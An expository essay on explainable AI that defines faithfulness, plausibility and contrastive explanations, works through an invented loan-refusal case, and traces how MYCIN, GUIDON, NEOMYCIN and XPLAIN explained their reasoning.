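# Why AI systems should answer "why": explainability from expert systems to language models

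## What an explanation is and what people want one for

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of AI research that tries to give people reasons for what an AI system concludes or does. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) traces the fairly recent name to a project of DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. The demand for explanations is much older. In the 1970s a group at Stanford University built MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on infections and the drugs to treat them, and soon concluded that physicians would want to see the reasoning behind the advice. Interest in the problem rose and fell with that generation of programs and came back in the 2010s with neural networks. *Asking 'Why' in AI* (Preece, 2018) argues that the fundamental problems stayed the same throughout.

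A knowledge-based system reasons from facts and rules that people, usually experts, have written down. MYCIN, whose rules link a patient's findings to likely organisms, belongs to a type called expert systems. A learned model gets its behaviour from numbers, called parameters, that a computer has fitted to data. A bank uses a learned model when it fits a formula to the records of its past loans and then scores new applicants with it. The difference matters because a specialist can read a rule in an expert system, whereas Preece remarks that the weights in a multi-layer neural network are unlikely to mean anything to anyone.

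A trace is a record of the steps a system took to reach an output, such as the list of rules MYCIN applied to identify an organism. A justification explains why a step makes sense in terms of the subject matter. For example, a lender counts missed payments against an applicant because people who have missed payments lately tend to miss more. *Explanatory Capabilities in the CREEK Knowledge-Intensive Case-Based Reasoner* (Kofod-Petersen, Cassens and Aamodt, 2008) shows both in a program that recognises situations on a hospital ward by comparing them with stored ones. The trace shows that a new situation matches an old one, partly because the same nurse is present and the times are close. A user may wonder why 10:02 counts as close to 10:40. The justification is that the times in the system run from 9:50 to 16:10, and on that scale the two are 95% similar.

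An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what produced the output, whether or not it sounds convincing. If the bank's formula turned someone down because of a missed payment, "you missed a payment" is faithful and "you change jobs too often" is not. An after-the-fact explanation comes from a separate procedure that runs once the output exists. For instance, a second program might blank out parts of a photograph one at a time, record which ones change the label, and present those parts as the reason for the label. Someone has to test whether such an explanation is faithful.

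### What people mean by "why"

These definitions leave open what makes an answer good. Miller (2017) thought most AI researchers relied on their own intuitions about this, so for *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* he surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. He takes an explanation to be an answer to a why-question, and the finding he stresses most is that why-questions are contrastive, meaning that people ask why one thing happened rather than another. Following the philosopher Peter Lipton, he calls the thing that happened the fact and the thing that did not the foil.

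Speakers usually leave the foil out. "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" might mean "rather than leave it closed", and then "because she was hot" is a good answer. If it means "rather than turn on the air conditioning", the same answer is useless, since being hot would explain either action.

A foil can leave the explainer with much less to explain. Miller imagines a program that sorts pictures of arthropods. A full account of why it labels a picture "beetle" would have to cover legs, stinger, eyes and wings, while explaining "beetle" rather than "spider" only requires mentioning the animal's six legs. But someone must work out which foil the asker has in mind. Defaulting to "rather than not a beetle" doesn't help because, according to Lipton, answering that question means listing all the causes.

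People also rarely expect the complete cause of an event. They select one or two causes, with some bias, from a possibly infinite number. Statistical generalisations don't satisfy them without an underlying cause, which is a problem for learned models because these rely largely on correlations. Miller concludes that showing someone a causal chain does not by itself explain anything to them. If he is right, even a perfect trace would still have to be turned into an explanation for most readers.

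Some philosophers doubt that every why-question has an implicit foil. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) credits Garfinkel and van Fraassen with early versions of the contrastive account and mentions Temple's dissent. Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller discusses, hold that people ask about plain facts out of curiosity, wanting an unbroken chain of causes, and ask contrastive questions when something unexpected happens. The dispute probably matters less for AI systems, because many people who ask a machine "why?" have just been unpleasantly surprised by it.

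A good answer also depends on its audience. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) point out in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* that a physician explains a diagnosis one way to the patient and another, more technical way to a colleague.

### What explanations are for

*Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the MYCIN team's 1984 retrospective on its work, gives five overlapping reasons for wanting an expert system to explain itself: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. Builders need to understand what is in the system to maintain it, and users need to understand it to use the system well. Explanations also help builders find the mistakes they make as they add rules a few at a time. Edward Shortliffe, who began the explanation work, originally had the program display its current rule to help with debugging. Users who feel an explanation has taught them something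 are likely to come back. The team considered acceptance and persuasion closely linked. A physician who has found the reasoning sensible on several test cases will more readily trust the program on new ones (acceptance). The physician is also morally and legally responsible for treating the patient at hand, so must understand why a recommendation is appropriate and sometimes needs persuading that it is.

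All five reasons belong to people who build the program or take its advice, and none to the patient. This omission became more serious once organisations began using learned models to make decisions about people directly. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, start from the person affected by the decision and name three aims: to understand the decision, to have grounds for contesting it, and to learn what would have to change for a better result next time. They propose the counterfactual explanation, a statement of what would have had to be different for the decision to change. Their example is a person earning £30,000 a year who learns that the lender would have approved the loan at £45,000. They argue that none of the three aims requires explaining the system's internal logic.

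People also want explanations so they can learn new things from AI systems. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, surpassed human players, but *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Sokol and Flach, 2021) observes that people can't learn most of its skill because its workings are opaque. Scientists would have the same problem with a program that outperformed them without showing them how.

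Oversight is the goal that has grown most with recent systems. It means checking what a highly capable system is doing and whether its developers should trust it. One tool for this is the natural language autoencoder, which translates an internal state of a language model into a few short pieces of English text. Its developers train the translator together with a second network, which tries to rebuild the original state from the text alone. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that successfully rebuilding the state shows only that the text contains enough information to identify it. The text could still be wrong about what the state does. They worry that a regulator who has read that the method reveals a model's "true thoughts" will treat its output as testimony.

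Some of these goals conflict. Miller grants that a less likely but more convincing explanation may win a person's trust better than the true cause. In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a 2019 review for DARPA, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues accept persuasion only when it results from understanding how the AI works, what mistakes it can make and what safeguards surround it. Their rule is safer, but a company selling an AI product has a motive to prefer whichever explanation is more convincing.

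### Who is asking

Preece identifies two groups who already wanted explanations from MYCIN, and describes their needs using a distinction from software engineering. Developers need explanations for verification, which means checking that they have implemented the system correctly. In the simplest case, a trace of the rules is enough. Users need explanations for validation, which means assuring themselves that the system properly models their problem. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (Preece, Harborne and colleagues, 2018) repeats the engineers' shorthand for the two, "building the system right" and "building the right system". It adds theorists, who mostly side with the developers, and ethicists (including policy-makers and critics), who mostly side with the users. It then suggests, while admitting that this may be an overgeneralisation, that the verifying groups need explanations drawn from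 the system's inner workings, while after-the-fact explanations often serve the validating groups well. This division seems a little too neat, because people who want to contest a decision care about what the system did and not how engineers built it, yet an after-the-fact explanation that misreports the reason will have them arguing against the wrong thing.

People affected by a decision often don't use the system themselves. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) distinguishes decision-makers, who want to know how far to trust a recommendation, from the people affected, who want recourse. One person's needs also change over time. A doctor new to a risk-assessment program first wants an overview of it and later wants its reasoning about a particular patient.

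Martens and colleagues note that regulators and auditors may demand rigorous documentation showing compliance with legal and ethical standards, and that this formality can conflict with the simplicity end users want. Some complaints that reach a regulator would remain even if the system's workings were fully explained. Mueller and colleagues relay four social problems identified by the computer scientist Ed Felten. An algorithm may be secret, or too complex for a layperson. It may also be well understood and still decide unreasonably, or leave people asking how its workings fit with a legal or moral code.

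### One refused loan, four answers

An invented case shows how far apart the answers can lie. A bank has fitted a small formula to its past loans. Every applicant starts with 50 points, gains 1 for each £1,000 of annual income, loses 2 for each £1,000 requested, loses 10 for each payment missed in the past two years, and gains half a point for each month at the current address, up to 24 months. The bank lends at 60 points or more. Anna earns £30,000, wants £10,000 and has missed one payment. Her file puts her at her address for six months. Her score is

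50 + 30 − 20 − 10 + 3 = 53,

and the bank refuses. In fact Anna has lived in the same flat for nine years. Six months ago the bank changed the way it writes addresses, and its software registered the new spelling as a move. With the correct record she would have scored 62.

To find faults, the developer needs the sum above and the source of each number: "The address term is based on a moving date that matches the date of our format change. Another 1,100 files have the same date."

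The loan officer is the user here and has to decide whether to follow the recommendation. An explanation for the officer could read: "The recommendation is refusal because the score is 7 points below the pass mark. The applicant's time at her address decides this case, and the score would pass with two years on file. It would help to check her documents before deciding."

Anna needs an explanation she can act on: "Our file shows that you moved six months ago. If that is wrong, you can send us a lease or an old bill and we will decide again. If it is right, we can lend you £6,500 today."

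The regulator is asking mostly about the applicants as a group rather than Anna, so the answer might be: "The formula has these four inputs and these weights. Age is not an input, but younger people move more often, so the address term lowers their average score by 4 points. Here are the decisions that the faulty dates changed, and what we did about each."

Anna's question also changes with its foil. Her brother has the same income, made the same request and has spent six months at a new address, and the bank lent to him. If she asks why it refused her but not him, the answer is her missed payment. If she asks instead why it refuses her now when it would have lent to her last year, the answer is the address entry, and only this question leads her to the error. None of the answers shows that she is a bad risk. Martens and colleagues stress that "Why did the system deny me credit?" and "Why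 am I not credit-worthy?" are different questions. A formula fitted to past loans mainly helps answer the first.

Now suppose the bank writes, "Your employment is too recent for a loan of this size." Anna changed jobs last spring, so this sounds right to her, but it is false because employment is not in the formula. Martens and colleagues use almost the same example of an unfaithful explanation. Anna may now needlessly stay in a job for two years while the wrong date remains in her file.

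A faithful answer can also leave out what she needs. "You scored 53 and we require 60" is correct but doesn't tell her what she could do. "With an income of £37,000 you would have been approved" is also correct and tells her how to change the outcome, but it draws her attention away from the mistake she could have contested. A bank can therefore hide a good deal by choosing which true statement to send.

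In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call how convincing an explanation is its plausibility, and insist on measuring it separately from faithfulness. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's reasoning. They write that an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case. Asking people to rate explanations will not expose the problem, because anyone who could tell that an explanation was unfaithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

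Nor does an explanation have to be faithful to improve users' decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that highlights random meaningful words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers that came with sensible-looking highlights and would make fewer errors, though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. Such a program could help a person decide whether to follow the model, but it would badly mislead a developer trying to repair it.

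They doubt that any explanation simpler than the model can be faithful in every case, and would rather ask whether it is faithful enough for a given use. Builders of AI systems have produced explanations since the 1970s by very different methods, usually with only some of the people who ask for them in mind. Their record lets us test which kinds of explanation serve which goals.

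## MYCIN answers WHY and HOW by retracing its rules, 1973–1980

MYCIN's explanations grew out of a debugging command. Shortliffe's RULE command printed the rule that had led the program to ask its current question, but it printed it in LISP, the project's programming language. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, people at the weekly research meetings noticed that the same rule in English would partly justify the question to a physician, and the team wrote a translator. When the first journal article on MYCIN appeared in 1973, the only explanation the program could give was an English version of the current rule.

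At about the same time, Anthony Gorry of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published *Computer-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making* (1973), an essay that greatly influenced the Stanford team. An earlier version, the working paper *Computer-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making Project* (1972), describes the experience behind it. Gorry had spent several years on a program that used probabilities to rank diseases and then picked the test or treatment with the lowest expected risk. On acute kidney failure, it made the same decisions as specialists in over 90% of the test cases. Gorry thought the tests were too easy because they involved few diseases and used rigid definitions. In one case, the program made the right diagnosis but missed that the patient also needed treatment for severe high blood pressure, which people with that disease seldom have. He could easily have patched this, but he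 had no idea how many more patches a usable program would need.

The kidney specialists Gorry questioned relied on many small rules, such as "if x is present and y is absent, try D first". They could state only some of these in advance. Many came out only when Gorry or his program made a mistake.

Gorry therefore wanted a program that experts could correct themselves, which required them to see its mistakes. He wanted it to identify the steps and facts behind a conclusion in terms physicians understand, so that an expert could change a step or fact. He also wanted users to be able to find out easily what the program contained on a given subject. In a session on congenital heart disease that he printed, his older program tells the user to look for a certain murmur and lists diseases with their probabilities on request, but nothing in the session explains why the murmur matters.

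The Stanford team wanted the same thing for the physicians who would take the advice. Davis, Buchanan and Shortliffe (1975) write in *Production Rules as a Representation for a Knowledge-Based Consultation Program* that avoiding a "black box" was perhaps their main reason for choosing rules over a purely statistical method. They argued that a statistical program could list symptoms and probabilities but had little to offer a user who interrupted it halfway through to ask why it needed a piece of information.

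### Rules and backward chaining

MYCIN had about 200 rules in 1975. Each had a premise, which was a list of conditions, and a conclusion to draw if they held. Under one rule, for example, if the patient had a bacterial infection of the blood, the culture came from a normally sterile site, and the organism probably entered through the gut, MYCIN concluded with a strength of 0.7 that the organism was *Bacteroides*.

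MYCIN applies its rules by backward chaining, starting from a goal and working back to the facts that would settle it. To identify an organism, the program fetches every rule with a conclusion about identity and checks the premises. If a premise concerns the organism's shape and the program has no value for it yet, finding the shape becomes a new goal, with its own rules to fetch. If the rules don't settle a goal, the program asks the user. For laboratory results, it asks first and tries rules only if the user doesn't know, because a physician will often already have the result.

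Nearly every question MYCIN asks therefore comes from a rule that serves some higher goal. This makes it fairly easy to tell users why MYCIN is asking.

### Certainty factors

The experts who supplied the rules rarely spoke of certainties. They used phrases such as "suggests" and "lends credence to", as *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* recounts, so the team gave each conclusion a certainty factor, a number from −1 (definitely false) to 1 (definitely true). A premise is only as certain as its weakest condition. If that condition's value is above 0.2, MYCIN multiplies it by the strength of the rule; if not, it ignores the rule. For example, a rule with a strength of 0.8 whose weakest condition is 0.5 contributes 0.4.

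Several rules may support the same conclusion. If the first contributes X and the second Y, both positive, their combined certainty is X + Y × (1 − X). For two rules at 0.6 and 0.4 this gives

0.6 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.76.

The first rule's value is 0.4 short of full certainty, and the second rule closes 40% of that gap. The order of the rules doesn't change the total.

MYCIN printed these numbers in its explanations, where readers could easily mistake them for probabilities. Adams showed how misleading that could be in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*. Suppose some evidence raises the probability of one hypothesis from 0.8 to 0.9 and of another from 0.2 to 0.8. The first is still more likely, but the original definition gives it a certainty factor of 0.5 and the second 0.75. The definition divides the rise in probability by the largest possible rise, so it measures what the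 evidence added without counting the probability the hypothesis already had.

Some of the numbers also combined likelihood with a judgment about danger. The rule for burned patients favours *Pseudomonas* over other organisms that can infect burns, partly because *Pseudomonas* infections are often fatal and resist most common antibiotics. That may be a sensible way to choose a drug, but a physician who read the number could not tell how much each factor contributed.

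Adams thought MYCIN performed well despite these problems because its chains of reasoning were short and its hypotheses simple. Certainty factors became the standard way of handling uncertainty in rule-based systems, according to *The Certainty-Factor Model*. Heckerman and Shortliffe, in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, later recommended replacing them with a method firmly based on probability theory.

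### The history tree

Randall Davis turned RULE into WHY and added a second command, HOW. Shortliffe, Davis and colleagues had a report on the program's explanations, *Computer-Based Consultations in Clinical Therapeutics*, ready by June 1974. WHY and HOW both use a record called the history tree, which MYCIN builds as it runs. Each node represents a goal and lists the question MYCIN asked, if any, the rules it tried, and whether each rule succeeded. For a rule that failed, the node also lists the condition that caused the failure. When a rule needs a value that MYCIN doesn't have, finding that value becomes a new goal below the current one.

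Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, print part of such a tree, which in simplified form looks like this:

```
identity of the organism    Rule 009 failed, Rule 003 succeeded
├── gram stain              user answered question 11
└── category                Rule 037 succeeded
    └── hospital-acquired?  question 15
```

When the user types WHY, MYCIN starts at the goal behind its current question, finds the rule that requires the answer, and moves up the tree to the goal that the rule serves. It prints the higher goal and then the rule, separating the conditions it has already established from those it has yet to check. If the user types WHY again, MYCIN repeats the procedure from the higher goal.

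HOW moves down the reasoning tree. Each line of an explanation is numbered, so the user can ask about a fact by typing, say, HOW 1.3. The program finds the node for that fact and lists the rules that established it, with their certainty factors, or gives the number of the question where the user supplied it. If MYCIN has not yet pursued the goal, a separate routine works out which rules it will try.

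The team built all of MYCIN's rules from a small set of functions (24 in 1975), and each function has a template that specifies the order of its parts. The explanation program uses these templates to turn any rule into English, including a new one, so nobody had to write an explanation for each rule. If someone edits a rule, MYCIN's behaviour and its explanation change together. This does much to make the explanations faithful, at least about which rules the program used.

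### Was the infection hospital-acquired?

Scott and colleagues illustrate both commands with a consultation about an unidentified organism from a blood culture. In question 15, MYCIN asks whether the patient acquired the infection in hospital, and the physician types WHY. Because a bare "why" can mean several things, MYCIN first states its interpretation, which is that the physician is asking why this is important to determine.

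MYCIN answers that this will help determine the organism's category. It has already established that the organism is gram-negative (the result of a standard staining test), rod-shaped, and facultative, or able to grow with or without oxygen. Under Rule 037, if the patient did not acquire the infection in hospital, there is strong evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*, and weak evidence (0.1) that it is *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*.

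If the user asks WHY again, MYCIN explains the next goal up. It needs the category to determine the organism's identity, using Rule 003. It has established that the culture came from a sterile source. If the organism also responds to air like at least one member of its category, the rule gives strong evidence (0.9) for each matching member as the organism's identity.

The physician then asks about the facts in the first answer, starting with how MYCIN established that the organism is facultative. MYCIN used rule 027, which gave 0.8 for facultative and 0.2 for anaerobic. When the physician asks how it established the gram stain, the program replies "You said so" and refers the physician to question 11.

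That last reply is probably more useful than it looks, because a physician who misread the laboratory slip could find the error there, much as Anna in the invented loan case needed to see the date behind her score. The physician can't learn from the session why an infection caught outside a hospital should point to the Enterobacteriaceae, because the rule doesn't include a reason.

### Why not streptococcus?

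Physicians could also type questions in ordinary English, during a consultation or afterwards. The program compared each question with about 50 patterns and looked up the words in a dictionary of some 1,400 medical and everyday terms, without seriously trying to understand the sentence. This worked fairly well because the vocabulary of infectious disease is narrow.

A physician could ask why MYCIN had not reached a particular conclusion. The program then found every rule that could have led to that conclusion and looked in the history tree for what had stopped each one. In an example from Scott and colleagues, a physician asks why MYCIN ruled out streptococcus. Only Rule 033 could have identified it, and the rule's second condition is that the organism is a coccus, or round. MYCIN had already found this condition false, so it never tried the rule. The physician then asks why the organism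 isn't a coccus, and MYCIN answers that it is definitely a rod, which excludes every other shape.

This fits Miller's account of why-questions fairly well. The physician has named the foil, and the program picks out a condition that kept it from being the answer. But MYCIN skips a rule as soon as it finds a false condition, so it may never check the others. The physician therefore can't conclude from the reply that MYCIN would have identified a round organism as streptococcus. To find out what would have changed the result, the physician would have to read the whole rule and compare it with the case.

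Sometimes MYCIN did not use a rule even though none of its conditions had failed. It may never have needed the rule, or using it would have meant reasoning in a circle. Rule 112 would have led to such a circle. To identify an organism, MYCIN needed to know about an earlier organism that might be the same. For that it needed the organism's response to oxygen, which in turn required the organism's category. Rule 112 could supply the category only if MYCIN already knew the organism's identity. MYCIN printed the whole circle on request.

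### What physicians said they wanted

The team had assumed from early on that physicians would insist on explanations. In about 1980, Teach and Shortliffe tested this assumption in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* with a questionnaire answered by 146 physicians. Of these, 85 had signed up for a Stanford course on medical computing. The other 61 were Stanford faculty or local physicians affiliated with the medical school, and made up the 41% who replied to a mailing sent to 149 people.

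The physicians rated 15 statements about what a computer consultant should be able to do, on a scale from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important).

| The system should … | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| explain its diagnostic and treatment decisions | 1.42 |
| be portable and flexible | 1.14 |
| display an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
| simulate physicians' thought processes | 0.64 |
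| never make an error in treatment planning | −0.25 |
| never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
| become the standard for acceptable practice | −0.80 |

Explanation came first on the full list, and the physicians agreed about it more closely than about any other item. Teach and Shortliffe concluded that physicians would reject a program that gave advice dogmatically, even if its diagnoses were impressively accurate.

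The ratings of 1.42 and −0.45 don't show that physicians preferred explanation over accuracy. The statement about diagnosis included the word "never", and a physician who cares a great deal about accuracy can still think it silly to demand perfection of a machine when no colleague achieves it. The questionnaire had no item on how accurate a program should be, and it didn't ask anyone to choose between a better program without explanations and a worse one with them. Stated wishes also can't show whether physicians would read the explanations on a busy ward or make better decisions if they did, and nearly half of the respondents had no experience with computers.

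Nearly everyone in the survey sample was an academic or had academic ties, so Teach and Shortliffe admit in a footnote that they cannot generalise with certainty to physicians nationally. But in their recommendations they see no reason to expect very different results from a national survey. The survey is reasonable evidence that physicians around Stanford liked the idea of a program that explains itself.

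### Limits the builders ran into

Davis and colleagues report that MYCIN's builders found it easier to ask the program what it had done than to trace through the code by hand. An expert who disagreed with a conclusion could go back through the steps and approve or correct each one, which is close to what Gorry had asked for.

Long chains of reasoning were harder to follow because each answer covers only one or two links. In one example, a physician wants to know whether MYCIN considered a patient's blood count. It did not, because it never needed Rule 109. It did not need that rule because it had no reason to determine whether the organism was a contaminant. Several other rules had already failed, one of them because the organism was not suspected to be a certain *Corynebacterium*. To learn this, the physician has to type two questions and the numbers of two rules, and then piece the answers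 together.

Davis and colleagues tried to help by letting users choose the size of the step. WHY 3 covers about a third of the distance from the current question to the top goal. They measured distance as −log(certainty factor) for each rule, so a rule that is true by definition, with a factor of 1, adds no distance and the explanation can skip it. They acknowledged that certainty factors aren't probabilities, and that a good explanation depends on what the particular listener has failed to understand, which the formula doesn't include.

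Some rules were also hard to read. A rule has to state its whole context in the premise, and the team found that rules with more than about six conditions were unwieldy. A few rules of the form "for each organism such that …" did not fit the standard format, and the program's explanations of them were unclear. In seminars in 1979 and 1980, members of the group reviewed poor answers and found that the same simple question could mean four or five different things, depending on what the user already knew and what had come before.

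The explanation program could read the rules, but it could not read the interpreter, the code that decides which rules to try and when. Scott and colleagues wrote a separate routine for each type of question and built the necessary facts about the interpreter into it by hand. Anyone who changed the interpreter would presumably have had to update these routines too, or the explanations would have described the old version. The program could not explain anything written as ordinary code without such extra work, so William Clancey looked into converting the procedure for choosing drugs from LISP into rules. The practice of asking about positive cultures before negative ones was at first only implicit in the order of the rules, and the program could explain it only after the team wrote it as a separate rule.

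A trace was least helpful when every rule was sound but the rules combined badly. MYCIN's format did not allow a rule of the form "if A or B or C, then D", so the builders split it into three. Suppose an expert thinks the findings support D at 0.4, whether a patient has one of them or all three. If a patient has all three, the separate rules bring the total to 0.4, then 0.64, then 0.784. A physician who types HOW sees three rules the expert would endorse, but no sign that the total is almost twice what the expert intended.

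Davis and colleagues knew that such effects were hard to catch, because a contradiction that arises through a chain of rules is harder to spot than two rules that differ only in their certainty factors. One problem of this sort occasionally led MYCIN to wrong conclusions. The program originally added up the evidence for and against a hypothesis separately, then subtracted the total against from the total in favour. With eight or nine rules in favour, the positive total could reach 0.999. A single contrary rule at 0.8 then cut the result to 0.199, just under the threshold of 0.2, and MYCIN treated the hypothesis as unsupported. Listing the rules involved would not have revealed the fault, which was in the arithmetic. In about 1977 Bill van Melle changed the formula to divide the difference by 1 minus the smaller of the two totals. The same evidence then gave 0.199 / 0.2, or about 0.995.

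## From retracing steps to giving reasons, 1979–1995

MYCIN's builders hoped that students could learn from its rules. By 1979 William Clancey had built GUIDON, a tutoring program that took medical students through MYCIN's cases and rules. He expected the engineering to be fairly routine because MYCIN could already explain its steps. Clancey (1983) reports in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* that those explanations helped students surprisingly little.

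One of his examples is a rule against prescribing tetracycline to patients under eight years old. MYCIN can print this rule and show where it applied it, but the program doesn't contain the reason for the rule, which is that tetracycline settles in growing bone and permanently blackens the teeth.

A student who knows the reason will remember the rule more easily and know when to break it. If a child's infection may be fatal, a physician may have to accept the stained teeth and prescribe the drug. A program that has only the rule would not recommend the drug even then.

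Deciding how much of the reason to give is hard. Someone could ask how the drug binds to bone, and after a few more questions the answers would be about the theory of chemical bonds. Clancey thinks an explanation can stop once it reaches something the listener already accepts. Most of MYCIN's rules against giving a drug are based on an unwanted change in the body, such as black teeth, and listeners don't need to be told why that is unwanted.

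### Strategy, structure and support

Clancey identified what else was missing by analysing Rule 543, the steroids rule. It applies to a patient with bacterial meningitis who takes corticosteroids, when the only evidence about the organism is circumstantial, and it suggests *E. coli* (0.4), *Klebsiella* (0.2) or *Pseudomonas*. In a session Clancey prints, MYCIN asks whether the patient is a "compromised host" (someone with weakened defences), and the physician has to type WHY three times to reach the steroids rule. MYCIN displays each goal along the way but never mentions what steroids have to do with *E. coli*.

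Clancey sorted the missing knowledge into three kinds.

| Kind | What it contains | For the steroids rule |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | a plan for the order in which to consider goals and hypotheses | look for factors that widen the list of possible causes |
| Structure | the classes of findings and diseases that the plan refers to | steroids are one of the things that compromise a host, and compromised hosts get unusual infections |
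| Support | the reason a finding bears on a conclusion | steroids weaken the immune response, so bacteria that normally live in the body can cause an infection |

MYCIN tries the rules for a goal in numerical order, which is the order in which the team entered them. It asks about alcohol before steroids because Rule 535, which concerns alcoholism, has the lower number. This sequence has no medical reason, so a student who wanted to know why would not get one.

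In other places the order has a purpose, but the rule doesn't show it. Rule 543 lists "meningitis" before "bacterial" so that the program settles the broad question before the narrow one. Rule 535 requires the patient to be over 17 because its author assumed that children aren't alcoholics and wanted to spare them the question. The age limit isn't evidence about the organism. MYCIN prints all these conditions in the same form, so a reader can't tell a medical finding from an instruction about what to ask next.

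To make strategy and structure explicit, Clancey reworked MYCIN's rules into NEOMYCIN, which he and Letsinger described in 1981. NEOMYCIN keeps the medical rules apart from general instructions for making a diagnosis. One of these instructions is to pursue the unusual causes of a hypothesis if it has any. When the hypothesis is bacterial meningitis, NEOMYCIN looks up the organisms its disease hierarchy labels as unusual causes, including *Listeria* and the gram-negative rods, and investigates each in turn. It checks whether the patient is a compromised host before it checks for a low white cell count, much as a physician would. The instruction doesn't mention any particular disease, so a student can apply it to other patients.

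NEOMYCIN's designers fixed the order of some of its general instructions without recording why. Like the other programs Clancey compared, it also contained no support knowledge.

He did test a way to add support to MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis. A small program related the evidence in each rule to the usual course of an infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to the site, multiplies and causes symptoms. Its explanation for the rule linking alcoholism to the bacterium *Diplococcus* was that alcoholics can breathe organisms from the mouth and throat into their lungs, and that they have weakened defenses against infection. Readers had to supply the remaining steps, including the organism's passage through the blood from the lungs to the membranes around the brain.

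Clancey found that physicians, when asked for the missing reasons, very often couldn't explain why the rules they believed and followed were correct. Others gave reasons so slowly and tentatively that they clearly hadn't been thinking of them while they worked. He suggests that experts leave out steps that stay the same from patient to patient, and that they may never have learned some of these steps. They think about causes when a finding is odd or when they are checking a diagnosis they have already made.

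A justification can therefore be medically sound without describing how a physician or program reached the conclusion. For teaching, it may not even have to be true. Medical students long learned that bacteria "eat" glucose, which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Biologists have since discredited this account, but Clancey still considers it a useful memory aid.

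### XPLAIN writes the program and keeps the reasons

William Swartout ran into the same problem at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with the Digitalis Advisor, a program that Gorry and two colleagues had built. Digitalis strengthens and steadies the heartbeat, but a toxic dose is not much larger than a helpful one. In 1979 Swartout had medical students and fellows run the program and ask questions aloud, which he answered himself.

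Some asked how the program had calculated a figure. Others didn't understand what its questions meant, such as whether abnormal but steady kidney function counts as "stable". A third group wanted justifications. One person asked why the program recommended temporarily reducing the dose. The patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis.

The program could answer questions about calculations by translating its own code into English, but it could not answer the question about surgery. In *XPLAIN*, Swartout (1983) compares such a program to a cake recipe, which a cook can follow without knowing what the baking powder is for. The programmer needs the reasons to write the code, but the code runs without them.

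His solution was to have a computer write the adviser and record how it did so. XPLAIN starts with two bodies of knowledge that people have written. The domain model contains facts about causes, but no instructions for what a physician should do. For example, too much digitalis increases the heart's automaticity, the tendency of other parts of the heart to take over from its natural pacemaker. Low potassium and high calcium in the blood also increase it. Increased automaticity can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous disturbance of the heartbeat.

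The domain principles contain the methods. The principle for anticipating a drug's toxicity has three parts:

- **Goal:** anticipate the toxicity of a drug.
- **Rationale:** look for a finding that causes a dangerous change which the drug, in excess, also causes.
- **Method:** if the patient has the finding, reduce the dose; otherwise keep it the same.

An automatic programmer, called the Writer, combines the two. It begins with the goal of administering digitalis and breaks it down into smaller goals, one of which is to anticipate toxicity. It finds the principle for this goal and searches the domain model for findings that fit the rationale. Low potassium and high calcium both fit, so the Writer makes a copy of the method for each:

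```
administer digitalis
└── anticipate toxicity
    ├── if potassium is low, reduce the dose
    └── if calcium is high, reduce the dose
```

It then breaks each line down further until it reaches operations the computer can carry out directly, such as multiplication. The completed tree is the refinement structure. Its lowest level is the working program, and the levels above record where each piece came from.

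The Writer also has to decide what the program should do for a patient with both low potassium and high calcium. It checks the domain model to make sure that neither finding causes the other, because otherwise the program would reduce the dose twice for a single problem. It also checks that having both is worse than having one. If so, it puts the two reductions in sequence and requires each to multiply the dose by a number below one, so that the dose can never become negative. In one of Swartout's examples, a patient's calcium is 13 and the threshold is 11. The program reduces the dose to

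0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20.

If low potassium called for the same factor, a patient with both findings would get 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.16.

When the finished adviser asks for the potassium level and the physician types "why?", XPLAIN looks up the goal above the current step, the rationale the Writer used, and the facts that matched it. It replies that it is anticipating digitalis toxicity, and that low potassium increases automaticity, which may lead to fibrillation. Digitalis does the same, it explains, so it will reduce the dose if potassium is low. If the physician asks "why?" again at the question about calcium, XPLAIN gives a shorter answer that leaves out the link to fibrillation, which the physician has just read, and points out the similarity to potassium.

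The causal links in these answers are the ones that led the Writer to include the checks, so the justification is faithful to how the program was written. A programmer could have typed the same sentences next to the code, but someone might later change the code without updating them. XPLAIN's method can't guarantee good medicine. If the domain model contained a false cause, the Writer would build a check on it and XPLAIN would justify that check just as fluently.

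Having to give reasons exposed one medical mistake. The old adviser treated myxedema, a disease of the underactive thyroid, as a condition that makes patients more sensitive to digitalis. When Swartout's team tried to derive this step, myxedema failed the test that its effect add to the others. They went back to the medical literature and found that myxedema slows the removal of digitalis through the kidneys, so the drug builds up in the body. Myxedema therefore belonged in a different part of the calculation. The old adviser's trace showed it setting a reduction factor to 0.67 and adding myxedema to several lists, which would hardly have helped anyone find the mistake.

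Such bookkeeping confuses physicians, so XPLAIN lets its builders mark steps that only programmers would care about. It omits those steps when explaining its reasoning to a physician but includes them for a maintainer.

Swartout admits that XPLAIN could not explain its checks on whether effects add up, although whether they do is partly a medical question. He also admits that it could not tell a physician how much a recommendation mattered. If it recommended a dose at two in the morning, the physician would have to know that a few hours' difference was unimportant and the patient could sleep.

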